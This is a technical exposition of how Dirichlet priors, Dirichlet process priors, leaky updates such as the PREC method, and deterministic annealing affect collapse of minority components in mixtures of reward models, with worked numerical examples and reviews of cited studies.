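Let $N_k = \sum_i \gamma_{ik}$ be the number of users that component $k$ holds, counting fractions of users under soft assignment. In the weight update, the part of the objective that depends on the weights is $\sum_k (N_k + \alpha - 1)\log w_k$. When the weights must sum to one, this is largest when each weight is proportional to its coefficient, so

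$$w_k = \frac{N_k + \alpha - 1}{N + K(\alpha - 1)}.$$

Each component therefore gets $\alpha - 1$ imaginary users. The smoothed weight is a weighted average of the unsmoothed weight $N_k/N$ and the equal share $1/K$, where the equal share has weight $K(\alpha-1)/(N + K(\alpha-1))$.

Gupta and Chen (2010), in *Theory and Use of the EM Algorithm*, call EM with a prior MAP EM, where MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the most probable parameter values given the data and the prior. A round still never lowers the objective. For any responsibilities that sum to one for each user, Jensen's inequality gives

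$$\ell(w, r) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_{ik} \log \frac{w_k L_{ik}}{\gamma_{ik}},$$

and the two sides are equal when the responsibilities come from Bayes' rule with the current weights and reward functions. Adding the log-prior to both sides changes neither fact. A round starts with the sides equal, then raises the right side by updating the weights and refitting the reward models. Since the left side is never below the right, it cannot end lower than it started.

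This guarantee covers the penalised objective but not the likelihood, which can fall. If EM starts from the true model of the running example with $\alpha = 11$, the first weight update lowers the expected log-likelihood of the 30 users by 1.1 nats.

### Values of α, and two conventions

The update returns the most probable weights. The average of the weights over the whole posterior (the distribution that combines prior and data) is instead

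$$\frac{N_k + \alpha}{N + K\alpha},$$

which adds $\alpha$ users to each component. With $\alpha = 1$ and counts of 30 and 0, the most probable weight of the empty component is zero, but its average weight is 1/32, or 0.03. The averages for one value of $\alpha$ are always the most probable weights for $\alpha + 1$.

Published formulas differ on whether they add $\alpha$ or $\alpha - 1$ to each component's count. *Decomposable priors for tree parameters* (2000), on mixtures of tree-shaped probability models, treats the Dirichlet parameters as fictitious counts and adds them to the data in full. A value of $\alpha$ copied from one convention into the other is therefore off by one fictitious user per component, which matters most when $\alpha$ is small.

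With $\alpha$ below 1, the update subtracts $1 - \alpha$ users from each component's total $N_k$. The penalised objective has no maximum, because it grows without limit as any weight approaches zero. An implementation can still apply the update by setting the weight to zero whenever $N_k$ is less than $1 - \alpha$. In the running example, the untrained component's responsibilities sum to 0.93 users after one round. With $\alpha = 0.5$, its weight becomes 0.015 instead of 0.031, and if its total falls below half a user, the component is removed permanently. Setting $\alpha$ below 1 is useful for removing surplus components, but it speeds up collapse when the small component represents a real group.

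### What smoothing prevents

Suppose hard assignment has put all 30 users in component 1. Without smoothing, component 2 has a weight of zero and no user can ever join it. With $\alpha = 2$, the weights are 31/32 and 1/32, so a user will move to component 2 if it fits their labels better than component 1 by more than $\log 31 \approx 3.4$ nats of log-likelihood.

The table shows this handicap for several values of $\alpha$, together with the weight of a component that holds 10% of the users.

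| $\alpha$ | Handicap of an empty component, 30 users | Weight of a component with 3 of 30 users | Handicap of an empty component, 3,000 users | Weight of a component with 300 of 3,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 0.100 | unlimited | 0.100 |
| 2 | 3.4 nats | 0.125 | 8.0 nats | 0.100 |
| 11 | 1.4 nats | 0.260 | 5.7 nats | 0.103 |
| 15 | 1.1 nats | 0.293 | 5.4 nats | 0.104 |

A larger $\alpha$ protects empty components more but also distorts the mixing weights more. With 3,000 users, a value that hardly changes the weights also does little for an empty component. Raising $\alpha - 1$ in proportion to the number of users would keep an empty component's disadvantage small, but then more data would no longer reduce the error in the weights.

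The amount of smoothing a component needs depends on how strongly users' answers favour it. In the previous section, component 1 had learned the pooled answers, while component 2 gave both answers equal probability on the contested comparisons. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, component 2 lost all its users under hard assignment. If the update starts from counts of 27 and 3, $\alpha = 7$ raises component 2's weight to 0.214, just enough for hard assignment to give it the users who answered B twice. A minority user's answers favour component 2 by 0.89 nats on average, and $\alpha$ has to be about 15 for that to outweigh the difference in log weights, which adds 28 imaginary users to the 30 real ones.

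With two contested labels per user, this larger value changes the weights but not the users' assignments. Users who answered B twice have already moved to component 2 at $\alpha = 7$, and users with one A and one B move only at about $\alpha = 78$, so component 2 gets the same three users for any $\alpha$ between those values.

### What smoothing leaves in place

Smoothing can at most make the weights equal, however large $\alpha$ is, so it cannot remove the 5.7-nat advantage of a trained component over an untrained one, which was calculated with equal weights. The imaginary users also have no labels, so under hard assignment an empty component keeps a positive weight but has nothing to train on.

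Smoothing can even hide duplicates. If both components are copies of the pooled model, their responsibilities equal their mixing weights. With $\alpha = 2$, each round then multiplies the distance of the weights from one half by 30/32, so the weights drift towards equality and the mixture looks healthy.

Fixing all weights at $1/K$ is the limit of smoothing as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Gene-Gene and Gene-Environment Interactions in Case-Control Studies*, fix the weights this way in mixtures of genetic subpopulations, and cite earlier work in which equal weights gave better estimates of the number of components than Dirichlet priors did. Their model also has a prior that lets components share the same parameters, so several equally weighted components can together represent one large group. A mixture of two separate reward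 models with fixed equal weights cannot represent a 9:1 split this way.

### How the distortion reaches the reward functions

With $\alpha = 11$ and counts of 27 and 3, the smoothed weights are 37/50 and 13/50, or 0.74 and 0.26. With 3,000 users in the same proportions, they are 0.897 and 0.103. These figures describe one update with fixed counts, but the new weights change the responsibilities in the next round, and the distortion can spread.

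Suppose EM has recovered the true reward functions. The table shows how the minority component's responsibilities change when its weight rises from 0.10 to 0.26.

| Answers on the contested pair | Users (expected) | Responsibility at weight 0.10 | Responsibility at weight 0.26 | Users gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | 17.4 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| one A, one B | 9.6 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.54 |
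| B twice | 3.0 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Under hard assignment, no user changes component, because users with one A and one B still go to the larger component. Under soft assignment, the minority component gains 2.4 users, and 77% of that gain comes from majority users. Most of the gain comes from users with one A and one B, whose responsibilities are determined by the mixing weights.

The refit then trains the minority component on more of the majority's labels, which raises its probability of A. The component now fits majority users better, so more of them are assigned to it. Starting from the true model with $\alpha$ kept at 11, soft EM proceeds as follows.

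| Round | Weight of the minority component | Its probability of A | Majority component's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| limit | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

By the sixth round, the component that described people who prefer B scores A higher. The final fit has two equally weighted components that both score A above B, one strongly and one slightly. This is a serious failure, and counting the users in each component would not reveal it.

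The likelihood does not counteract this drift in the long run. The expected answers to two contested comparisons determine only the overall frequency of A and how often users give the same answer twice. These two quantities are too few to determine three parameters, the weight and the two probabilities. The final fit matches the expected answers exactly as well as the true parameters do, and the prior selects it because its weights are equal.

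Any $\alpha$ above 1 leads to the same result, though smaller values take longer to reach it. With $\alpha = 2$, the minority component has a weight of 0.15 and a 0.24 probability of A after three rounds. Having more users also slows the change without altering the result. With 3,000 users and $\alpha = 11$, the weight moves by less than 0.003 per round, so training would probably stop long before the reward functions changed much.

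More labels from each user protect better. With three contested comparisons, the expected answers determine the weight and both probabilities, and the likelihood begins to counteract the prior. Once there are enough labels to make every assignment nearly certain, the counts stay at 27 and 3, the weight settles at 0.26, and the reward functions hardly change. The remaining error in the weight matters only if a developer uses the weights, for example to average rewards over the population.

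### Priors on the reward functions

A prior can also apply to the components' own parameters. In a Gaussian mixture, a component can shrink onto a single data point and make the likelihood infinite. To prevent this, Fraley and Raftery (2007), in *Bayesian Regularization for Normal Mixture Estimation and Model-Based Clustering*, replace the maximum-likelihood fit with the most probable fit under a very weak prior, worth a small fraction of one observation. They still use EM to find the fit. The prior removes the infinities, and when the fit without a prior has no such problem, the results are similar.

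The closest counterpart in a reward mixture is the component that holds one user and memorises 20 labels. Its reward gaps can grow without limit, even though its likelihood is bounded. A simple prior adds $c$ imaginary labels to each side of every comparison, so that one real label gives a probability of $(1 + c)/(1 + 2c)$ instead of 1.

With $c = 0.056$, about as weak as Fraley and Raftery's prior, the component gives each of its user's answers a probability of 0.95. The previous section showed that a component this confident fits a second minority user 4.3 nats worse than the pooled model does. With $c = 0.5$, the probability is 0.75 and the deficit falls to 1.9 nats. The weak prior therefore keeps the gaps finite, but the pooled model still fits the second user better under either prior.

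Priors on the reward functions can address the part of collapse that smoothing does not. If the prior pulls an untrained component towards the pooled reward function rather than towards equal rewards, the component already predicts the common answers and the 5.7-nat gap disappears. But a component that starts exactly at the pooled function is a duplicate, so it also needs some initial difference on the contested comparisons.

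### Surplus components in the full posterior

The calculations so far estimate a single best set of parameters. A fully Bayesian analysis keeps the whole posterior distribution, and the same prior can then have a different effect. *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models* (Rousseau and Mengersen, 2011) studies what happens as data accumulate in a mixture with more components than the population has groups. Such a mixture can represent the true distribution either by leaving an extra component empty or by having it duplicate another component and share its weight. The paper proves that the posterior tends to empty the extra components if the prior satisfies a restriction.

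Under a Dirichlet prior with parameter $\alpha$, the posterior empties surplus components if $\alpha$ is below $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters in each component, and merges them with real ones if $\alpha$ is above $d/2$. The posterior favours the representation with more prior probability near it. An empty component can have any reward function, while a duplicate has to match another component in all $d$ parameters, so a larger $d$ favours emptying. A larger $\alpha$ makes weights near zero less probable, which favours merging.

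Suppose a population has a single set of preferences, and we model 20 separate comparisons with a mixture of two components. Each component has 20 reward gaps, so the boundary is at $\alpha = 10$ if the theorem's conditions hold. With $\alpha = 2$, the full posterior would tend to leave one component empty. But the most probable fit with the same $\alpha$ has two identical components of equal weight, because duplicating a component doesn't lower the likelihood and the prior density is highest at equal weights. So advice about $\alpha$ from the Bayesian literature doesn't carry over directly to smoothed EM.

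The boundary is even less informative for a neural reward model, which may have billions of parameters. If $d$ counted all of them, every practical $\alpha$ would be far below $d/2$, but that count is hard to justify because many settings of the parameters give the same rewards.

The usual sampler for the full posterior also treats empty components differently from EM. In the version Malsiner-Walli and colleagues describe, each round draws an assignment for every user, then weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha + N_k$, then each component's parameters. The sampler draws an empty component's parameters from the prior alone, so they change every round, whereas under hard-assignment EM they would stay the same.

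Ferrari, Franco Villoria and colleagues (2026) tested small values of $\alpha$ in *Informed Asymmetric Dirichlet Priors for Multivariate Bernoulli Mixture Models*. Their data had the same form as the running example, where each unit gives a set of yes-or-no answers and units in the same group have the same answer probabilities. They simulated 100 units with 20 or 50 answers each, from 2, 5 or 10 groups, and fitted 15 components with $\alpha$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The symmetric prior generally overestimated the number of groups at all three values.

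Their alternative gives a few components a larger $\alpha$ and sets it to 0.01 for the rest. The number of favoured components is a soft upper limit on the number of groups. This prior estimated the number of groups better when there were 2 or 5, but with 10 groups it missed some when the limit was set below 10. The simulations are weak evidence about whether these priors rescue minority groups, since all groups had the same expected size and differed on nearly every answer.

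On 1,796 images of handwritten digits, the sampling method with a symmetric prior jumped from 6 groups at $\alpha = 0.01$ to 15, the maximum available, at 0.1, and also gave 15 at 0.5. The asymmetric prior gave between 12 and 15 groups. Neither prior recovered the true number of digits, which is 10.

### Dirichlet processes and the probability of collapse

A Dirichlet process prior does not fix the number of components. It can be constructed by setting $\alpha = c/K$ in the symmetric prior, where $c$ is the concentration parameter, and increasing $K$ without limit. Each component's $\alpha$ then approaches zero, so most of the infinitely many components stay empty. *Bayesian Density Estimation and Inference Using Mixtures* (Escobar and West, 1995) develops efficient simulation methods for mixtures with this prior. *The Infinite Gaussian Mixture Model* (Rasmussen) uses such a mixture to avoid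 choosing the number of Gaussian components in advance.

The weights can be drawn by breaking a stick of length one. Component 1 takes a random fraction of the stick, component 2 takes a random fraction of what is left, and so on. Each fraction follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and $c$, so a small $c$ tends to give most of the stick to the first few components. If users arrive one at a time, user $i$ starts a new component with probability $c/(c + i - 1)$. The probability that a given user belongs to a component that holds more than a share $t$ of the population is $(1-t)^c$.

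One parameter therefore controls both the number of groups and how unequal they are. For the expected number of groups among 30 users to be two, $c$ has to be about 0.28. The prior then gives a user an 82% chance of belonging to a component with more than half the population, and a just over 50% chance of belonging to one with more than 90%. This happens to be reasonable for the running example, but if the two groups were similar in size, the prior would still strongly favour a dominant component.

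In *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, Lee (2026) measured how much the choice of prior on $c$ affects collapse. He simulated 100 sites, such as schools in a trial, whose true effects came from 5, 10 or 30 components. He fitted 200 datasets per condition, using only a noisy estimate of each site's effect, and recorded the posterior probability that all sites belong to one cluster, which he calls the collapse probability.

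Lee compared a common default, a Gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 1, with priors based on an expected number of clusters. His count-calibrated prior sets the expected number to the true number. A further adjustment, Dual-Anchor, applies when that prior gives a site more than a 40% chance of belonging to a component with over half the population. It lowers the chance to 40% or less, allowing some change in the expected number of clusters. The table gives the average collapse probabilities when sampling error was large.

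| Prior on the concentration | 5 components | 10 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| Count-calibrated | 62% | 27% | 0.1% |
| Dual-Anchor | 32% | 27% | 0.1% |

Under the default prior, the collapse probability was almost the same whether the data came from 5 components or 30, so the results reflect the prior far more than the data. With 10 and 30 components, the count-calibrated prior needed no adjustment, so the last two rows agree in those cases.

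A lower collapse probability did not mean better recovery of the groups. With five components, Dual-Anchor raised the average cluster count from 1.75 to 3.00, closer to the truth, but the errors in the estimated site effects were similar. In a separate test with 10 true components, Lee changed only the expected count in the prior, from 5 to 20, and the posterior count rose from 1.5 to 15.0. When the data are weak, setting a high expected count in the prior will therefore produce a high posterior count.

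Lee also put 60 of the 100 sites in one component and either centred it among the others or let its position vary. When the site estimates were precise, centring it gave fewer clusters and a higher collapse probability. When they were noisy, its position made little difference to the number of clusters. The analogous case in a reward mixture is a majority whose tastes lie between those of two minorities. The minorities' differences partly cancel in the pooled answers, so a single model looks adequate.

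The same dependence on the prior appeared in real data. For the effects of small classes in 79 Tennessee schools, the collapse probability was 56% under the default prior, 20% under the count-calibrated prior and 6% under Dual-Anchor. Widening the priors on the location and spread of the components raised the Dual-Anchor probability to 32%, so these priors matter as well as those on the weights. The estimated effects for individual schools hardly changed between the default and Dual-Anchor. Lee therefore recommends reporting results under several priors.

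Someone who wants to estimate each school's effect can accept this uncertainty about the clusters. Users of a mixture of reward models can tolerate less of it, because they train language models on the components' reward functions. Whether a minority has its own component can determine what the language model learns for that minority.

### A Dirichlet process over preference orderings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, combine a Dirichlet process prior with Bradley-Terry components. They mostly study the choices of language models, with one set of human choices for comparison. Seven models compared 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each component has a score for each of the 50 items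 and its own probability of answering at random. They truncate the stick-breaking prior at five components.

Their mixture draws a new component for every comparison, so, like MiCRo, it cannot combine labels from the same person. It has to detect groups from inconsistencies between pairs, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A more often than a single set of scores allows. In the running example, no two comparisons share a response, so one reward function reproduces all the pooled frequencies and the method would find no groups.

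The prior is also sensitive to the number of comparisons. Chawla and colleagues approximate the expected number of occupied components after $m$ comparisons as $c \log(1 + m/c)$. One answer for each combination of item pair, prompt wording and order makes 9,800 comparisons. The expected number is then 1.1 with $c = 0.1$ and 4.9 with $c = 0.5$. They used both values of $c$ in tests on simulated data.

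The mixture fitted to human choices about self-driving cars has three components, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. Choices in the largest tend to protect children and pregnant women, while those in the second protect doctors and executives at their expense. A single ranking would hide the second group of choices. Because the components group comparisons, the 26% is a share of choices, not necessarily of people.

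Several components also appeared in tasks with one correct answer. Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights by the exponential of their entropy, which is 1 when one component has all the weight and 5 when five share it equally. For OLMo 3 7B, it was 4.86 on city populations. They interpret the multiple components in these tasks as persistent confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, ranked Denver third in two components and 41st in the dominant one. A component with substantial weight therefore does not by itself show that a group has different values. Results so close to 5 also suggest that the five-component limit may have constrained some fits.

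The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the self-driving car dilemmas. On simulated data, Chawla and colleagues recovered the scores almost perfectly with one component. With five, the correlation between true and estimated scores was 0.95 in their detailed example, and most of the error was in the components with the smallest weights. Recovery failed when many components agreed on most items or when random answers dominated.

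## Leaky updates: training each component a little on everyone

Dirichlet prior smoothing keeps the mixing weight of an empty component above zero, but the component still has no labels to train on. A leaky update fixes this by training every component on every user's labels, with full weight for the component's own users and a small weight, called the leak, for everyone else. Kim and colleagues use this rule in PREC, their method for robots. They prove that it never lowers a bound on the likelihood, and they test how well the resulting robots suit their users.

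### The PREC method

PREC's users each rate a different sample of movement segments as good or bad, so two users with the same tastes may have no segment in common. PREC therefore starts by training an encoder that all users share, a network that turns the robot's state and action at one moment into 128 numbers. A second network uses those numbers to predict how the state will change next. This stage uses no ratings. *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*, another version of the paper, explains that one user's ratings cover a limited and skewed set of movements and contain errors that could spoil the encoder. PREC then discards the second network and freezes the encoder.

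Each component is a reward head made of three small networks on top of the encoder. The head's rewards over a segment combine into a score $R$, and $\sigma(R)$ is the probability that a user in that component rates the segment as good. The likelihood $L_{ik}$ is again the product over all of a user's labels.

Training alternates two steps for eight rounds. The first assigns each user $i$ to the component $z_i$ with the largest responsibility, which is hard assignment. The second is the leaky refit,

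$$r_k \leftarrow \arg\max_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_{ik} \log L_i(r), \qquad \omega_{ik} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_i = k, \\ \nu & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $L_i(r)$ is the likelihood of user $i$'s labels under reward function $r$. Kim and colleagues set the leak $\nu$ to 0.05. With $\nu = 0$ the refit is the usual one for hard assignment. Once the heads are trained, an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm produces one control policy for each component.

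### What the leak repairs

Kim and colleagues introduced the leak to stabilise the early rounds and protect small components. The running example shows how it could do this. Without the leak, a component that held one minority user and gave each of that user's answers a probability of 0.95 fitted a second minority user 4.3 nats worse than the pooled model did. With the leak, the other 29 users' labels have the combined weight of 1.45 users. After an exact refit, the component gives the first user's usual answers on common comparisons a probability of 0.94, but their accidental ones only 0.47. It is then expected to fit the second user 0.15 nats worse than the pooled model does.

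If both users answered B twice on the contested comparisons, the component with the leak fits the second user better than the pooled model does, by 0.7 nats on average. Without the leak, it would fit that user 2.0 nats worse than the pooled model. So with equal mixing weights, the leak lets the small component gain a second member.

The leak also removes the 5.7-nat disadvantage of an untrained component. With a leak, an empty component trains on all 30 users at weight 0.05. Multiplying every label's weight by the same number does not change the best fit, so an exact refit teaches the component the common answers in one round. The small weight should not slow training much either, because PREC uses AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size.

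### The theorem

Kim and colleagues show that PREC's two steps never lower a certain lower bound on the log-likelihood, provided that the mixing weights stay fixed. The bound treats the leak as a rough substitute for responsibilities. For each user, define

$$q_{ik} = \frac{\omega_{ik}}{1 + \nu(K-1)},$$

which sums to one over the components. With two components and $\nu = 0.05$, every user counts as 95.2% a member of their own component and 4.8% a member of the other, however clear their labels are. The bound is

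$$\mathcal{F}_\nu = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_{ik} \log \frac{w_k L_{ik}}{q_{ik}} \;\le\; \ell.$$

The inequality is Jensen's, as in the argument for smoothed EM.

Neither reassigning users nor refitting the components lowers $\mathcal{F}_\nu$. Moving a user to another component only rearranges that user's $q_{ik}$, so $-\sum_k q_{ik}\log q_{ik}$ stays the same. The rest of the user's contribution is largest when the largest $q_{ik}$ goes to the component with the largest $w_k L_{ik}$, which is the component the assignment rule picks. The refit changes only the term $\sum_{i,k} q_{ik}\log L_{ik}$, which is the refit's objective divided by a constant. An exact refit maximises this term, but a few gradient steps suffice as long as they do not lower it. No set of labels can have a probability above one, so $\mathcal{F}_\nu$ is at most zero. Since its value never falls and is bounded above,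 it converges.

The theorem is about the value of the bound, and the likelihood itself can fall. In the running example, the true model already maximizes the expected likelihood, so any leaky refit that changes the predictions lowers that likelihood. The difference between $\ell$ and $\mathcal{F}_\nu$ is the total KL divergence from each user's $q_{ik}$ to their true responsibilities. Soft EM reduces this difference to zero in every round by setting $q_{ik}$ equal to the responsibilities. The theorem also doesn't rule out collapse, because the bound can converge at a fit with two copies of the pooled model.

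Kim and colleagues remark after the proof that the theorem does not cover stabilisers that modify the mixing weights, such as Dirichlet-style smoothing and balanced reassignment. They give no formula for either and do not measure their effects.

The proof does extend to learned weights if the update uses the leaky counts. Let $n_k$ be the number of users assigned to component $k$. With the assignments fixed, the weights that maximise $\mathcal{F}_\nu$ are

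$$w_k = \frac{n_k + \nu(N - n_k)}{N\,(1 + \nu(K-1))}.$$

An empty component then keeps a weight of 0.048 in a two-component mixture, which puts it 3.0 nats behind a component that holds everyone. This gap is the same for 30 users and for 3,000, whereas under smoothing with $\alpha = 2$ it grows from 3.4 to 8.0 nats. But the error in the weights doesn't shrink with more users: a component with 10% of the users always gets a weight of 0.138. If a Dirichlet prior is added to the bound in the same way, the guarantee covers the bound plus the log-prior. Plain user counts would break the guarantee, because a weight of zero for an empty component sends $\mathcal{F}_\nu$ to minus infinity. Balanced reassignment, which moves users to keep components near a target size, can lower the bound by taking users from the component that fits them best.

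### Experiments with scripted users

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, four standard simulated robots with different numbers of legs. The 30 users were scripted programs that scored each segment of movement on three qualities, such as stable posture and low energy use. Each user weighted the qualities differently and labeled a segment "good" if its weighted score exceeded 0.5.

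The first test used 50 labels per user and measured clustering with the silhouette score, which compares each user's distance to their own cluster with the distance to the nearest other cluster. The best possible score is 1. Kim and colleagues measured the distances between the users' true weights, which PREC never receives. The table gives averages over the four robots.

| Method | 2 components | 3 components | 5 components |
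|---|---|---|---|
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Estimate each user's weights, then cluster them | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Train a network for each user, then cluster the predictions | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The second method had an advantage because it used the three qualities directly, while PREC had to learn from the robots' movements. PREC was still far ahead with five components. Kim and colleagues attribute this to pooling labels within a component during training, which avoids estimating each user's tastes separately from 50 labels. With two components on Walker2d, however, PREC scored 0.625, slightly below the second method's 0.643. The test didn't include a version of PREC without the leak, so it doesn't show how much the leak contributed to the result.

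The ablation separates the two parts of the method. It used 50 labels per user on Hopper and Walker2d and 100 on the other robots, and averaged the results across two, three and five components. A user's utility is their own score for the movements of the policy trained for their component. Each cell below gives the mean utility of all users, then the mean for the worst-off 30%.

| Robot | Neither part | Leak only | Shared encoder only | Both |
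|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.786 / 0.555 | 0.784 / 0.545 | 0.790 / 0.565 | 0.798 / 0.574 |
| Ant | 0.413 / 0.132 | 0.417 / 0.141 | 0.436 / 0.146 | 0.468 / 0.165 |
| Hopper | 0.680 / 0.564 | 0.643 / 0.510 | 0.747 / 0.553 | 0.766 / 0.585 |
| Walker2d | 0.482 / 0.188 | 0.512 / 0.425 | 0.551 / 0.364 | 0.577 / 0.481 |

With the shared encoder, adding the leak raised mean utility on all four robots, by between 0.008 and 0.032. Without the encoder, the leak raised the mean on Ant and Walker2d, but lowered it slightly on HalfCheetah and from 0.680 to 0.643 on Hopper. Averaged over the robots, the leak alone made almost no difference (0.589 against 0.590). The variant with neither part, which Kim and colleagues describe as the weakest, did better than the leak-only variant on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

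At least one figure in the ablation must be wrong. For Ant with neither part, Kim and colleagues report a mean utility of 0.413 and a geometric mean of 0.421, but the geometric mean of non-negative numbers can't be larger than their ordinary mean.

The largest effect is on Walker2d's worst-off users, whose utility rose from 0.364 to 0.481 when the leak was added to the encoder. The leak could have helped by keeping a component from emptying for users with unusual tastes, or by giving each head more labels to learn from, even if no component was close to emptying. Without counts of the users in each component, the ablation cannot distinguish these explanations.

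In another test on Hopper, Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels per user. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC did substantially better than either a single shared model or a separate model for each user. With 500, the separate models had the highest mean utility.

### Empty components become duplicates

With a leaky update, a component with no assigned users trains on all users equally, so it learns their pooled answers. If all users are assigned to the other component, that component learns the same answers, and the mixture collapses in a different way, into two copies of one model.

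A duplicate is better placed than an untrained component because a small difference on the contested comparisons can now attract users. Hard assignment with equal weights will split the users on whatever differences remain between the two heads. But only two comparisons are contested, and 18 are common. If the heads differ by chance and by similar amounts on each comparison, the split will mostly follow accidental answers to the common ones. Both components may then hold many users even though neither describes the minority, so user counts would make the fit look better than it is.

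### Small groups learn other people's preferences

The leak also changes components that hold the right users. Suppose a component holds a share $s$ of the population. Users of other components then supply a fraction

$$\frac{\nu(1-s)}{s + \nu(1-s)}$$

of its training weight. This exceeds one half when $s$ is below $\nu/(1+\nu)$, which is 4.8% for a leak of 0.05.

The next table shows the formula's results for groups of different sizes, using the preferences from the running example. The component's own users pick A on a contested comparison with probability 0.2, and everyone else picks it with probability 0.8. All assignments are correct.

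| Group's share of users | Training weight from other users | Learned probability of A | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.23 | −1.22 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| 10% | 31% | 0.39 | −0.46 |
| 5% | 49% | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| 2% | 71% | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 83% | 0.70 | 0.84 |

When the minority is 10% of users, as in the running example, the component still ranks B above A, but its reward gap is only a third of the true −1.39. Training a language model on this reward would therefore favor B less strongly. The fit is much better than the pooled one, losing 0.16 nats per minority user instead of 1.27. At this group size, a leak above one ninth (about 0.111) would reverse the ranking. For a group of 2%, a leak of 0.05 is enough to reverse it.

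Collecting data from more people does not reduce the distortion, because the formula does not depend on the number of users. It does shrink the error that Dirichlet smoothing adds to the weights in each update. Collecting more labels from each user doesn't reduce the distortion either, because a majority user keeps a weight of 0.05 in the minority component even when their labels leave no doubt about their group. Soft assignment would reduce that weight towards zero.

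When each user has only two contested labels, hard assignment with fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the minority component only the users who answered B twice. The error from the leak can offset this one.

| Assignment in the running example | Learned probability of A, no leak | Learned probability of A, leak of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| every user in the correct group | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| two contested labels, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.26 |
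| two contested labels, equal weights | 0.38 | 0.42 |

In the second row, the leak brings the component close to the true 0.2 only because, with this example's numbers, other users' labels happen to offset the biased selection of members. As users supply more contested labels, the assignments improve, the selection error disappears, and the learned probability moves towards 0.39. In the third row, users with one A and one B also join the minority component and cause most of the error.

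PREC's own tests were less demanding. With thirty users spread evenly over five components, each component's group contains 20% of the users, and users outside the group supply a sixth of that component's training weight.

### Earlier leaks, and one that ends

Before PREC, *Learning in an Uncertain World* (Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues, 2016) used a leak to train networks that make several guesses about an uncertain outcome, such as where a person's hidden elbow is. Without the leak, each example trains only the guess closest to the right answer, so if one guess starts closest to every answer, the others never train. The paper therefore gives the closest guess a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and divides $\varepsilon = 0.05$ among the others, so that they move slowly until they are closest to some examples.

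Dividing the leak among the other components weakens its effect on each one when there are many. In a mixture of five reward models, Rupprecht and colleagues' weights would let other users outweigh a component's own only if the component's share of users was below 1.3%, compared with 4.8% in PREC. *Anomaly Detection With Multiple-Hypotheses Predictions* (2018) points out that if the leak is large enough to give all guesses equal weight, they all converge to the solution of a single-guess model.

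Makansi, Ilg and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks*, found that even with a leak of 0.05, surplus guesses drift to a point between the real outcomes and form a false cluster there. An empty reward model drifts to the pooled answers in the same way. They instead train all guesses on every example at first, then only the closest few, and finally only the closest one, so no pull towards the average remains by the end of training.

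They compared the rules on simulated traffic scenes, where a network made 40 guesses about the future positions of a car and a pedestrian. Lower is better in both columns.

| Training rule | Error of the closest guess | Distance between all guesses and the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| closest guess only | 6.96 | 3.94 |
| leak of 0.05 | 7.94 | 2.82 |
| shrinking number of guesses | 9.84 | 1.89 |

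The shrinking rule matched the overall distribution best but had the largest error for the closest guess. That error may matter more in a mixture of reward models, because each user depends on one component, and plain hard assignment had the lowest. With only two components, the shrinking rule in effect trains both on everyone and then switches to hard assignment, so it relies on chance differences to separate them.

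A developer could instead reduce the leak during training. In the running example with correct assignments, a leak of 0.01 gives A a probability of 0.25, and a final refit without the leak gives the true value of 0.2.

### Deterministic annealing

Deterministic annealing also starts by training every component on everyone, but it separates the components according to the evidence. *Convergence of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures with Unbalanced Mixing Coefficients* (2012) describes the EM version, which Ueda and Nakano introduced in the 1990s. It changes only the responsibilities, to

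$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{(w_k L_{ik})^{\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} (w_j L_{ij})^{\beta}}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ rises from near 0 to 1 during training, as *Parsimonious Shifted Asymmetric Laplace Mixtures* (2013) explains, and the rest of EM stays the same. At $\beta = 0$ every user belongs equally to all components. According to *Fitting large mixture models using stochastic component selection* (2021), the objective that EM maximizes then has a single optimum, and the local optima return as $\beta$ approaches 1.

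The components separate in steps, and *Online Deterministic Annealing for Classification and Clustering* (2021) shows the number of distinct clusters growing this way as annealing proceeds. The running example has one such step. When two components are both close to the pooled answers, each round multiplies a shared difference on the two contested comparisons by $1.17\beta$ and a difference on a common comparison by $\beta$. Below $\beta = 0.86$, all differences shrink and the components merge. Between 0.86 and 1, the contested difference grows while accidental differences on common comparisons shrink toward zero, a selection that does not occur when a leak is followed by hard assignment.

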